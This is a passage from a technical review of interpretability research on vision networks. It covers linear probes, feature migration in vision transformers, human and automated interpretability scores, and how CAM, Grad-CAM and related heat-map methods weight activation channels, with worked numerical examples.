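The two studies also differ in the layers they measured, since Zhou and colleagues counted detectors in one late layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged scores across layers. The rising count is more relevant to someone who wants to know which named concepts a layer represents, and the falling MIS to someone who plans to inspect the units one by one.

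### What linear probes can read

A layer can also gain readable information without any single unit becoming clearer. Researchers measure this with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a label or quantity from a weighted sum of all the layer's activations. They train the probe without changing the network.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, tracked probes as three networks trained. Two learned to classify handwritten digits and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and probes predicted the classes more accurately as training went on. The third was InceptionV3, a convolutional network, which they trained for 1,000 epochs on 5,640 texture photographs.

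For InceptionV3, they used probes to predict 17 properties of each image, such as its contrast or its share of blue pixels. They measured success with R², the proportion of the variation in a property that the probe accounts for. R² generally increased during training, except for the share of white pixels, where it was already high by epoch 50 and then barely changed.

The researchers also trained a copy of InceptionV3 on randomly assigned labels, which it could learn only by memorising the images. Probe results improved during training for this copy too. The two copies did not differ significantly for nine of the 17 properties, including green, blue and black, but R² was clearly lower in the memorising copy for seven others, including orange, red and contrast. Colour can therefore become easier to read from a layer even when the network's labels are meaningless, so better probe results don't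 prove that the network has learned useful categories.

The gradual rise in R² during training is better evidence of a change in interpretability than the comparison with an untrained InceptionV3. On 376 new images, the probe for cyan had a mean squared error of about 200,000 with the untrained network and 0.07 with the trained one. The share of cyan pixels must lie between 0 and 1, so even a probe that always guessed the average would have an error below 1. An error of 200,000 suggests that the calculation became unstable, and it doesn't show that the untrained layer lacked information about colour. The untrained ResNet-50 had colour-dependent units, which suggests that random layers can contain such information.

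Probe results and unit scores can move in opposite directions because a probe can combine every unit in the layer. Rotating AlexNet's conv5, for example, removed most of its concept matches but no information that a linear probe could use. Training could have a similar effect if it spread a property across more units. A probe would then detect the property at least as well as before, while each unit became harder to predict. Graziani and colleagues did not score individual units, so they did not observe this directly.

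### Features that appear, last and move in a transformer

Three 2026 studies tracked vision transformers during training. None computed the MIS, so they cannot confirm the ResNet-50 curve, but they show in more detail what happens inside the layers.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. Besides image patches, the network processes a class token, a list of 192 numbers that gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. The network uses the token's final values to choose a class. For many combinations of checkpoint and layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to re-express the class token as 960 candidate features.

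To follow a feature, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how strongly each activated it, then looked for similar rankings in other layers and at other checkpoints. From the matches, they mapped where and when the feature was detectable and calculated its average layer near the start and end of its active life. They classed a feature as migrating if this average shifted by more than one layer. They classed it as stable if the average shifted by less than half a layer and the feature spent at least 70% of its active life within one layer of its main position. They treated features spread across many layers as a separate group.

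Most migration happened early in training and went towards the image. No more than about 4% of features migrated deeper at any checkpoint and layer. Where movement was strongest, features shifted an average of about 2.5 layers towards the image, so information first detectable in a deep layer could later be read from a shallower one. Features in some early layers lasted for much of training even though their position was unstable. Features that formed in middle and deep layers early in training tended to disappear sooner.

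Järve and colleagues also checked which images activated the features. They called a feature class-specific if its activation for one ImageNet class was more than twice as high as for any other. The number of these features grew during training:

| Checkpoint | Active features examined | Class-specific features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| Epoch 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
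| Epoch 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| Epoch 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. This is consistent with the idea that networks learn general patterns first and class-specific patterns later, but it does not show that later features are harder to understand. A feature that responds to only one breed of dog may be complex for the network to compute but easy for a person to recognise.

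Deep layers stabilized earlier and more completely than shallow ones, the reverse of the order Zeiler and Fergus described. This may be partly because Järve and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.75 for each layer closer to the image. In the usual form of this technique, the first of 12 layers has about 4% of the last layer's learning rate, so it would settle later.

The class token may also contribute to the difference. It starts out the same for every image and picks up information from the patches layer by layer, so in the first few layers its features reflect only a small part of what the network computes from the image. Zeiler and Fergus, by contrast, looked at channels that process the image directly.

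The researchers found broadly similar migration in a second transformer trained on a version of ImageNet with ten broad categories, although it affected later layers more in that model. They studied only supervised training and recommend repeating the experiment with other random starts and designs. The method also depends on each autoencoder finding the same feature again, so a feature that seems to vanish may still be present in a different form.

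The evidence for migration comes only from transformers. A ResNet's shortcuts might also make a feature detectable in several layers. But convolutional networks have no class token, and the results for AlexNet and the ResNet-50 do not track features across layers.

### Orientation across OpenCLIP checkpoints

*IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler property, the angle of stripes in an image. It used the public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a 32-layer transformer with 632 million parameters, trained to match images with captions. The test images contained stripes at 36 angles, in five widths and four positions.

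They calculated how strongly each unit preferred one angle. They then shuffled the angle labels many times to see how strong a preference could arise by chance, and counted the unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a preference at least as strong as the real one. They compared every checkpoint with an untrained copy of the network, since random weights can also make some units respond more to certain angles.

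Training increased the number of selective units in early and middle layers, while deep layers gradually lost selectivity. The layers nearest the image reached their final level very early. This matches Zeiler and Fergus's observation that lower layers settle first, so there is some evidence for this order in both convolutional networks and transformers. However, Järve and colleagues found that this order doesn't hold for every measure or training set-up.

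The loss of selectivity in deep layers also fits the hypothesis that networks replace simple detectors with complex ones. But Mohan and colleagues measured only selectivity for orientation, so their results do not show what replaced it. They suggest that the deep layers came to represent the meaning of the image instead, which is plausible, but testing it would require a separate measurement at each checkpoint. They also tested only transformers, and they used images of stripes, which are much simpler than the photographs these networks normally process.

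In trained transformers, linear probes could still recover the angle of the stripes with an R² above 0.95 in every layer tested, including layers where stripes at similar angles no longer produced similar overall activations. The units of a deep layer can therefore lose their clear preferences for an angle while the layer as a whole retains the information. This could allow probe results to improve while the MIS falls.

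### Changing concepts in Sparse CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed the training of CLIP to make its final output easier to interpret. They expanded the output to 55,296 features and set negative values to zero, which left fewer than 1% of the features active for a typical image by the end of training. They compared checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training, listing the words and images that most activated each feature.

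At the 1% checkpoint, most features already responded to both words and images, and in the inspected examples the two matched closely in meaning. The main difference from the finished network was that activation density, which combines how often and how strongly a feature responds, was about ten times as high.

But by the first checkpoint, at 1% of training, Sparse CLIP had already seen about 130 million images, because the full run made about six passes through 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The ResNet-50 processed roughly that many images in all 100 of its epochs. If Sparse CLIP had a brief early peak in interpretability, it could have ended long before the first measurement.

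Some features later changed their meaning. One responded to footballers before it narrowed to Lionel Messi. Another switched from goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham. A third responded at first to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally detected the dog rose, a wild flower, while still responding to its hips.

These changes resemble those in AlexNet, where some units switched from detecting roads to detecting cars and airplanes, so units can change concept in both convolutional networks and transformers. How often this happens in networks trained from scratch is unclear, because both groups of researchers described selected examples. Zhou and colleagues counted changes across a whole layer only for fine-tuning.

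Qin and colleagues leave open whether the changes in Sparse CLIP reflect new knowledge or noise. They also warn that results from a network trained to be sparse do not transfer directly to ordinary CLIP. They scored interpretability numerically only for the finished networks, so the scores can't show whether the features became easier or harder to understand during training. The early match between words and images has no equivalent in an image classifier such as a ResNet-50, because it occurs only in networks that learn from both.

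## How training data, objective and architecture affect interpretable units

Researchers compare finished networks to learn whether a different dataset, training task or design produces more interpretable units, since checkpoints of one network show only how it changes over time. The cleanest comparisons change one thing at a time. Comparisons of well-known networks cover many more designs, but those networks usually differ in several ways at once.

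### Scenes and objects as training data

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last convolutional layer of each network, where they found the most detectors. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had detectors for more distinct concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly single objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes.

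Talk slides from MIT CSAIL (2017), the laboratory where they worked, give the number of object detectors in a scene-trained AlexNet, and workshop slides from MIT CSAIL add three more networks:

| Network | Training images | Units in layer | Object detectors | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
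| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |

In AlexNet, training on scenes instead of ImageNet nearly doubled the number of distinct objects that units detected. The effect in the ResNet was much smaller, and its direction depends on whether one counts detectors or distinct objects. The ImageNet version had more object detectors but covered fewer objects, so it had more units per object. One likely reason is that ImageNet has many categories of dog, which could lead many units to detect dogs.

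The number of distinct concepts a network detected also depended on its design. Zhou and colleagues ranked ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the ResNet layer is also eight times as wide as AlexNet's. Among the scene-trained networks in the table, 38% of ResNet's units detect an object, compared with 32% of AlexNet's, a modest difference. The number of distinct objects divided by the number of units is much higher for AlexNet, at 16% compared with 4%. VGG had the highest ratio when Zhou and colleagues included all types of concept. They prefer the count of distinct concepts because it measures how many concepts a layer covers, but it is a poor measure of how easy a typical unit is to understand.

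### Training tasks without class labels

Bau and colleagues compared training tasks using ten self-supervised networks, all based on AlexNet. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and they report on the project page that none was nearly as interpretable as networks trained with labels.

The detectors seemed to match what each task required. The network that learned to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as input. The network that predicted sounds from video frames had a unit that matched cars with an IoU of 0.063, not far above the cut-off of 0.04. For the network that solved jigsaw puzzles, the best object or part match was "head", at 0.091. The network that learned by tracking patches through videos matched textures better, with 0.167 for "chequered". Bau and colleagues hypothesise that units come to represent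 the concepts a network needs for its task, and that textures are enough for tasks such as colouring and tracking.

However, a network can develop object detectors without class labels. Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch as part of a system that captions photographs, using five human captions per image. Many object detectors appeared in its last convolutional layer. Captions name the objects in a picture, so the emergence of object detectors may depend on whether the training signal refers to objects rather than on whether it consists of category labels. The comparison with the self-supervised networks is inexact, because this network had a different design.

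### Dropout, batch normalisation and fine-tuning

Bau and colleagues also varied the training procedure while keeping the AlexNet design and the scene photographs the same. The starting weights have little effect on the number of detectors, so large differences between the variants are unlikely to be due to chance.

One variant left out dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The standard version used dropout only in the fully connected layers near the output. The variant's conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with about 50% for the standard version. A change near the output can therefore affect what units in earlier layers learn to detect.

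Another variant added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer. Accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. Bau and colleagues explain the drop by comparing it with their rotation experiment, in which mixing a layer's units removed most concept matches without removing any information. Batch normalisation gives all channels a similar average and spread, which removes differences in scale that may otherwise hinder mixing during training. The concepts would still be present in the layer, but fewer would line up with single units.

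Bau and colleagues offer this as an intuition and did not test it. A test could search the normalised network for combinations of units that match the missing concepts, many of which should reappear if the explanation is right. ReLU still treats each channel separately in a normalised network, which creates some pressure during training to keep concepts aligned with units. Batch normalisation also doesn't rule out interpretable units, because ResNets use it throughout and had the largest number of distinct detectors. It may lower the count in a given network, while greater width and depth raise it by more.

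Fine-tuning a network on new data can change the concepts its units detect. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNets from ImageNet to scenes and from scenes to ImageNet, nearly half of the conv5 units changed concept. Two dog detectors in the ImageNet network became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures, while several units in the scene network became dog detectors. The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch and reached that accuracy sooner. A fine-tuned network's units can therefore reflect its earlier training data as well as its latest task.

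### Nine networks judged by people

The two-choice task in the 2023 human study by Zimmermann and colleagues does not depend on a fixed list of concepts, as detector counts do. They chose nine networks that differed in size, design and training data. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. They also included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations to an image designed to mislead a classifier.

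When people saw photographs as examples, most differences between the networks were not statistically significant. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. When people saw synthetic images instead, scores fell as accuracy rose. Synthetic images were more helpful for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one.

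The researchers sampled different kinds of layers in different networks. In GoogLeNet they took units only from the last layers of its blocks, and in the transformers only from the feedforward layers, which process each patch separately. A small difference between two networks could therefore come from the layers sampled.

The study's suggestion that very large datasets help later layers at the expense of early ones is also uncertain. It rests on the two CLIP networks, which saw far more images than the others but also learned from captions instead of categories. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the training task.

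Participants can also do better than chance on the two-choice task without seeing what strongly activates the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task with two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which gave almost no information about what activated it. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the image that looked more like the weakly activating examples.

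The original scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on the correction used, since dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives about 0.57 for both networks. With either correction, the ResNet-50 loses its lead, and differences of a few points on this task are not good evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

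### Average scores across 835 networks

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated MIS to extend the comparison to 835 networks, nearly all from a widely used software library. The networks differed in design and training data, but all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. Their average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet again scored highest.

The clearest units were about equally clear in every network, with scores near 0.95. Average scores differed mainly because of the least interpretable units. In the networks whose scores varied most, they formed two clusters. The larger cluster resembled the distribution in other networks, while the smaller one lay just above 0.5, so its units were almost unpredictable. A network with a low average can therefore still have a majority of units that are as easy to predict as those of a higher-ranked network.

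More accurate networks tended to have lower averages, with a linear correlation of −0.54 in the paper's scatter plot of the results and −0.5 in its text. A correlation of −0.54 means that accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation between networks, so accurate networks can still have high scores. Input resolution seemed to make no difference.

The MIS may share the weakness that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. Its formula rewards a correct image for being unlike the weak examples, so it can exceed 0.5 even when the strong examples are uninformative. The effect on the ranking is unknown because their control experiment covered only two networks. Many of the 835 networks are also variants of the same designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 distinct designs would.

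### Pointing at and describing features

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, networks trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

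The researchers tested features rather than individual units. They used sparse autoencoders to extract several thousand features from each network's last layer, then chose 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

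Participants saw a synthetic image that activated the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly and a heat map for each photograph. In the pointing task, called localizability, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the description task, called semanticity, they wrote a short description of the feature. The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400 from the 377 people who passed their checks.

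A click's score depends on how the heat at that point ranks among all the points in the new photograph. The average heat scores 0.5 and the maximum scores 1. For instance, if 70% of points are cooler than the average, a click on a point hotter than 85% of the image ranks halfway between the average and the maximum, so it scores 0.75. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, although random clicks would average 0.40 in this example.

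They scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity between the description and the most active parts of the nine photographs, as judged by a separate CLIP network, and a description of an unrelated feature scores about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100, were:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
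|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models and was trained on labelled data, scored higher than all of them on every measure. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

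The size of the gap depends on the heat maps used for scoring. The main analysis used RISE, a mask-based method. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B remained first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Instability in the autoencoders' features seems to be a smaller problem. Only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared when the researchers trained a second autoencoder, but leaving out the unstable features changed no network's pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

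A more basic limitation is that ViT-B is the only network of matching size trained on labelled data, so its advantage could come from some other aspect of its training. The choice of features may also have helped it, since features that matter for ImageNet categories could be especially clear in a network that learned from category labels. The results for all four foundation models agree with those from the early self-supervised networks. The CLIP and SigLIP results also show that text in the training data does not guarantee features as clear as ViT-B's.

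### Local activations and DINOv3

Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to understand in networks where activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. They scored this locality from 0 (activity spread evenly over the image) to 1 (activity in a single pixel). Across the six networks, locality correlated with pointing scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). People can point at or name a wheel, but when a feature covers half a street scene, they have to guess what the highlighted areas have in common.

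The correlations probably overstate how well this is established. The researchers measured locality from the same RISE heat maps that participants saw and that were used to score their clicks. A second measure, based on how well the heat maps compress, correlated significantly only with agreement. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation maps were and its human scores. This does not contradict the later result, because participants in the two-choice task did not have to say where a unit was active, and differences between whole networks need not hold between units. But it suggests that local activity helps most when people have to locate or describe a feature.

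DINOv3's training objective explicitly encourages local features, and its pointing score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. Its agreement score was also higher, but its plausibility score was almost identical. The objective may explain the higher scores, but CLIP matched DINOv3 at pointing without it, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ in other ways, including the size of their image patches. Researchers would need to train otherwise identical networks with and without the objective to test its effect.

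Networks also tended to score higher on interpretability if they resembled people in their judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. This correlation was about 0.85 with one dataset but weaker and not significant with another. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as those between two butterfly species, showed no clear relationship with interpretability.

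### Whether more capable networks are less interpretable

The MIS study found that more accurate networks had less predictable units, but Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between interpretability and performance and concluded that the two are largely independent. However, the two studies' correlations with ImageNet accuracy are similar. The rank correlation between accuracy and pointing scores was −0.48 among the six transformers, compared with −0.59 in the scatter plot for the 835 networks.

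The main difference is the sample size. With only six networks, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. A result of −0.48 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so it neither confirms the negative relationship nor rules it out. The 2026 study therefore doesn't show that capability and interpretability are independent.

The relationship may also vary with the kind of capability. Colin and colleagues found that pointing scores had a correlation of −0.54 with how well the networks' representations supported labelling every pixel of a scene, and 0.12 with how well they supported recognising which patches belong to the same object. Both correlations come from the same six networks, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

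The studies also measured different things, so neither result directly checks the other. The MIS averages included units from nearly all layers of convolutional networks and transformers, while the 2026 scores describe autoencoder features from the last layer of transformers. If accurate networks have low MIS averages because some of their units respond to several unrelated patterns, an autoencoder could remove part of that disadvantage by separating the patterns.

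In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier for 40 human actions on features from each network's last convolutional layer. Networks with a larger number of distinct object detectors tended to be more accurate. Much of this trend may come from the gap between networks trained with labels and self-supervised ones, which formed two separate clusters. However, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 was the most accurate network but had fewer distinct object detectors than the scene-trained version.

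The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they can during training. A large, accurate network can cover more named objects than a small one and still have more units that people can't predict. The trade-off the MIS study suggests therefore concerns the average unit, and the evidence for it is mostly correlational. The ResNet-50 whose score fell as it trained comes closer to isolating the effect of accuracy, because its design and data stayed the same, but the length of training changed along with its accuracy.

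## How activation maps are turned into heat maps

An activation-based heat map combines all the units of a layer, predictable or not, into a single map for one input image. The weight given to each unit's activation map determines whether the heat map shows where the layer is active or which regions support a particular class.

### Averaging every channel

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, proposed the simplest version, the Label-free Activation Map, which gives every channel the same weight. Let Aₖ(x, y) be the value of channel k at grid position (x, y), and let K be the number of channels. The method first averages the channels at each position:

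M(x, y) = (1/K) × Σₖ Aₖ(x, y)

It then subtracts the smallest value of M from every position and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest values, so that the results range from 0 to 1. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The whole procedure takes one forward pass through the network and needs no label or gradient.

Rescaling discards the overall strength of the response. An image that barely activates the layer gets a map that peaks at 1, just like an image that activates it strongly. Readers can therefore compare the heat between regions of one image but not between images. The same is true of the other methods, which normally rescale their maps.

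The average also doesn't show how many channels contribute to the heat at a position. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, a position gets as much heat from 100 channels with values of 0.2 as from two channels with values of 10.

### Weighting channels by the classifier

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which makes the map specific to a class. It works for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, as a ResNet-50 does. If wₖ is the linear layer's weight for channel k and the class being explained, the map is:

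CAM(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(x, y)

These weights are the right ones because of how the network computes the raw class score, S. Adding up the weighted means of the activation maps gives the same result as adding up the weighted maps first and taking the mean over positions afterwards:

S = Σₖ wₖ × mean(Aₖ) = mean of CAM(x, y) over all positions

This leaves out the bias, a constant that the linear layer may add for each class. Apart from the bias, the map divides the raw score exactly among the grid positions. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of a mean, which multiplies every value by the same number, but rescaling removes this difference.

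Different classes produce different maps of the same image. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

The map divides the raw score exactly among grid positions, but not among pixels, because each position depends on a large area of the image. It also does not explain the probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a region that raised the "dome" and "palace" scores equally would be hot in both maps without changing the relative probabilities of the two classes.

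CAM's main practical drawback is that it requires a specific network design. To use it on AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer, and then train the networks further. The share of ImageNet validation images that VGG misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The resulting heat maps explain the altered networks, which may not use the same image regions as the originals.

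### Weighting channels by the gradient

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to compute the weights without altering the network. They used the gradient of the class score, which measures how quickly the score would change if a given activation increased slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the raw class score and the activation maps of the chosen layer.
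2. Work backwards from the score to find its gradient with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get that channel's weight, αₖ.
4. Add up the weighted maps, set negative values to zero with ReLU, and enlarge the result.

In symbols, the weights and the map are:

αₖ = mean of ∂S/∂Aₖ(x, y) over all positions

Grad-CAM(x, y) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(x, y))

Grad-CAM works with fully connected layers and with outputs other than class scores, such as a word in a generated caption. It needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image.

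When global average pooling feeds a single linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from ReLU and a constant factor. On a grid with Z positions, pooling divides each activation by Z and the linear layer multiplies it by wₖ, so each activation adds wₖ × Aₖ(x, y) / Z to the score. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position in the channel, and so is Grad-CAM's weight, which is the average of those gradients. For the last stage of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by 49, and rescaling the map removes this factor. The main text of *Grad-CAM* gives the two sets of weights as equal, but the derivation in the appendix includes the constant.

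Selvaraju and colleagues added ReLU to show only what supports the class, since positions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without ReLU, the error rate in a box-based localisation test on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, which is good evidence that ReLU helps to locate objects. However, negative values are also part of the score, so the finished map hides any region that counted against the class.

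A class-specific map can show that a network relies on the wrong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers retrained it on a more balanced set, the maps highlighted features like white coats and stethoscopes, and the network did well on a balanced test set.

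### An example with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid. Channel 1 has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 has the value 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The class being explained has a weight of −1 for channel 1 and 3 for channel 2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
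| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain average | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum with class weights | −4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The same sum after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The plain average peaks at the top left, where the layer is most active. With the class weights and ReLU, only the bottom right remains, where activity supports the class. Activity at the top left lowers the score for this class, so ReLU removes it.

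If the network ends in global average pooling, the raw class score is the mean of the weighted sum, or (−4 + 6)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM's weights are −0.25 and 0.75, so its map has a value of 1.5 at the bottom right instead of 6. The two maps look the same once each is scaled so that its highest value is 1.

Another class might have weights of 2 and −1. Its weighted sum is 8 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right, so only the top left is hot after ReLU. The plain average stays the same because it does not depend on the class.

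### Other ways to choose the weights

Several later methods keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) combines only the positive gradients, in unequal proportions, aiming to cover several instances of the same object in one image. XGrad-CAM gives more influence to gradients at positions where the channel is active.

Other methods avoid gradients because, according to Pham, gradients can become very small in deep networks, and the channel with the largest gradient-based weight isn't always the one that raises the class score most. Ablation-CAM sets each activation map to zero in turn and uses the relative drop in the class score as its weight. In the two-channel example, removing channel 1 raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5, and removing channel 2 lowers it to −1. The weights are therefore −2 and 3, so Ablation-CAM does not reduce to CAM even in this simple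 network. It also needs an extra pass for every channel, or 2,048 for the last stage of a ResNet-50.

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that combine the activation maps into the mask that gives the highest class score when applied to the image. Score-CAM also uses masks but tests each activation map separately. Eigen-CAM ignores the class and uses the first principal component of the activations, which is the combination of channels that captures the most variation across positions.

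### Uses and limits of a label-free map

CAM and Grad-CAM need an output to explain, but a self-supervised network has no class scores. Karjauv and Albayrak developed LaFAM mainly for such networks. Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a network has learned to respond to relevant objects or to accidental features of its training images. Averaging the activation maps at least shows whether the activity falls on the objects or the background.

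A label-free map can also help when an image contains several objects. In Karjauv and Albayrak's examples with two different objects, LaFAM highlights both, while Grad-CAM concentrates on the one that matches the predicted class. A user could instead draw a separate Grad-CAM map for each object, but only if the network has a suitable class for each.

They also show misclassified images in which LaFAM highlights the labelled object and Grad-CAM highlights something else. They suggest that the network may have detected the labelled object, but that another object in the scene gave a wrong class a higher score. This is plausible, and comparing the two maps could help to diagnose an error. But they criticise Grad-CAM because its maps can be misleading when the prediction is wrong. A map for the wrong class should highlight whatever supported that class, because someone investigating the mistake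 needs that information. If the correct label is known, the user can also generate a Grad-CAM map for that class.

LaFAM cannot show which class the activity supports, or whether it supports any. A positive activation lowers a class score when its weight is negative, as the largest activation, 4, does in the two-channel example. Karjauv and Albayrak write that activations after ReLU represent a positive contribution to the output because they are never negative, but this inference does not hold for a class score.

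A hot region over a dog therefore doesn't prove that the network recognised a dog. The active channels might respond to fur, to animals in general or to the outline of any object. In a self-supervised network, a classifier added later might also ignore many of the channels that made the region hot.

### One weight for the whole map

Grad-CAM has a different weakness. It gives each channel a single weight and applies it at every position, even if later layers use the channel differently in different parts of the image. Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that a single weight can only scale or invert a whole activation map, so it cannot remove one part of the map and keep another.

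Suppose a channel has two positions, top and bottom, each with a value of 2, and the final layer multiplies the top value by 4 and the bottom value by 0. The top adds 8 to the score and the bottom adds nothing, but Grad-CAM assigns both a heat of 4 because it multiplies each value by the average gradient, which is 2. If the final layer multiplied the bottom value by −2 instead, the average gradient would be 1 and both positions would have a heat of 2, although the bottom would lower the score by 4.

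This cannot happen at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, because every position in a channel then has the same gradient. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. The problem can arise in networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position, and when Grad-CAM is applied to an earlier layer of any network.

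### Heat in a part of the image the network cannot see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem by building a network that could not use the bottom of its input. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16, which left final activation maps of 14 by 14 positions. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows of these maps at zero throughout training.

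The five remaining rows still receive information from well below the corresponding part of the image, because their receptive fields are large. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. They call this region, which covers 24% of the image, the dead zone.

The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design with no weights blocked. The researchers think the drop in accuracy was small because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

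They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per kind of animal. Every image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind entirely or mostly in the dead zone. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. These composites have an obvious seam, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another.

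The researchers scored each heat map by comparing its heat in the dead zone with its heat in the whole image:

μ = √(sum of squared heat in the dead zone / sum of squared heat in the whole image)

A correct map would score 0. A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. The average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
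| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
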